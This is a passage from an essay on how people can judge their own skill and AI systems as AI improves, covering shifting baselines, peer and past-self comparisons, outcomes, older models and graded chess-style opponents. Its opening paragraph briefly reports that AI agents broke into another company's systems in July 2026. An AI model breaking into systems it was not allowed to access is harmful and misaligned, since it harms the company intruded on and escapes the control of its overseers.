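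Public reaction to accidents may be changing too. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked whether the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the incident didn't prove AI had become an independent intelligence. He may well be right, but software breaking into another company's systems would once have been alarming even without that proof.

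Climate scientists guard against shifting baselines by comparing temperatures with those from a fixed period, often before industrialisation. Researchers could do the same for AI by keeping old models running and giving people the same tasks every few years, with and without AI. Otherwise, people who have always written with AI may not know how well anyone wrote without it.

### What could replace human performance

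People may not need to invent new reference points, because they already have several others, most obviously other people. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite research in which employees who learned what their colleagues earned became less satisfied if they were paid below the median, which suggests that people readily compare themselves with peers. Altman thinks this will last, because people are "hard-wired" to care about what other people do and don't care much about machines. A translator can learn where she stands in her profession by comparing herself with peers, at least if everyone has similar access to AI, but she can't learn this way whether clients will still need translators or how good the machines are.

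She could also compare herself with her own past. In 1975 the psychologist Philip Brickman applied Helson's theory to happiness and suggested that people judge their lives against the recent past. As Replication Index (2026) explains, this leaves them without a fixed anchor, so the same life can seem good after bad years and bad after good ones. The comparison works better for a skill if there is a record of past performance. A guitarist who can play a piece she couldn't play last year has improved, regardless of what machines can do. But she may still be a poor guitarist, and she will find the comparison discouraging when she is eighty. The comparison is also misleading if the software improved rather than the person, as may be the case for someone who now writes better reports with a newer model.

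Outcomes don't have this problem, because a treatment that saves 90% of patients still does so after people get used to it. A hospital can use them to choose between a doctor and a machine without understanding how either reaches a diagnosis. But the hospital needs many similar cases and timely results, so outcomes are little help with a decision a government makes only once. They are also a poor way for people to judge themselves when the result is joint work, as it was for the copywriters who used AI.

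People can also judge an AI system by comparing it with an older one. Someone who has worked with a model for two years knows roughly what to trust it with, and can understand a claim that its successor makes a tenth as many mistakes. Such comparisons are the natural replacement for "as good as a graduate", and they have no upper limit. However, they only work for people who know the older system well, and companies tend to withdraw old models. They are also less useful when there is a long gap between systems, as at the hospital.

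A weaker AI can even help people judge their own ability. Many chess programs let users choose the level of their opponent, so an amateur who beats a level she used to lose to knows she has improved. Programs could provide similar graded opponents in debating or mathematics. The levels would mean more to her if she also knew which other people could beat them, and the scale would then include human performance again.

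None of these comparisons would help a mathematician understand an AI's proof. She needs an explanation that starts from ideas she already has. Similarly, the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero needed researchers to choose examples for them. A faster AI could write such explanations sooner, but the mathematician would still have to read them at her own pace.
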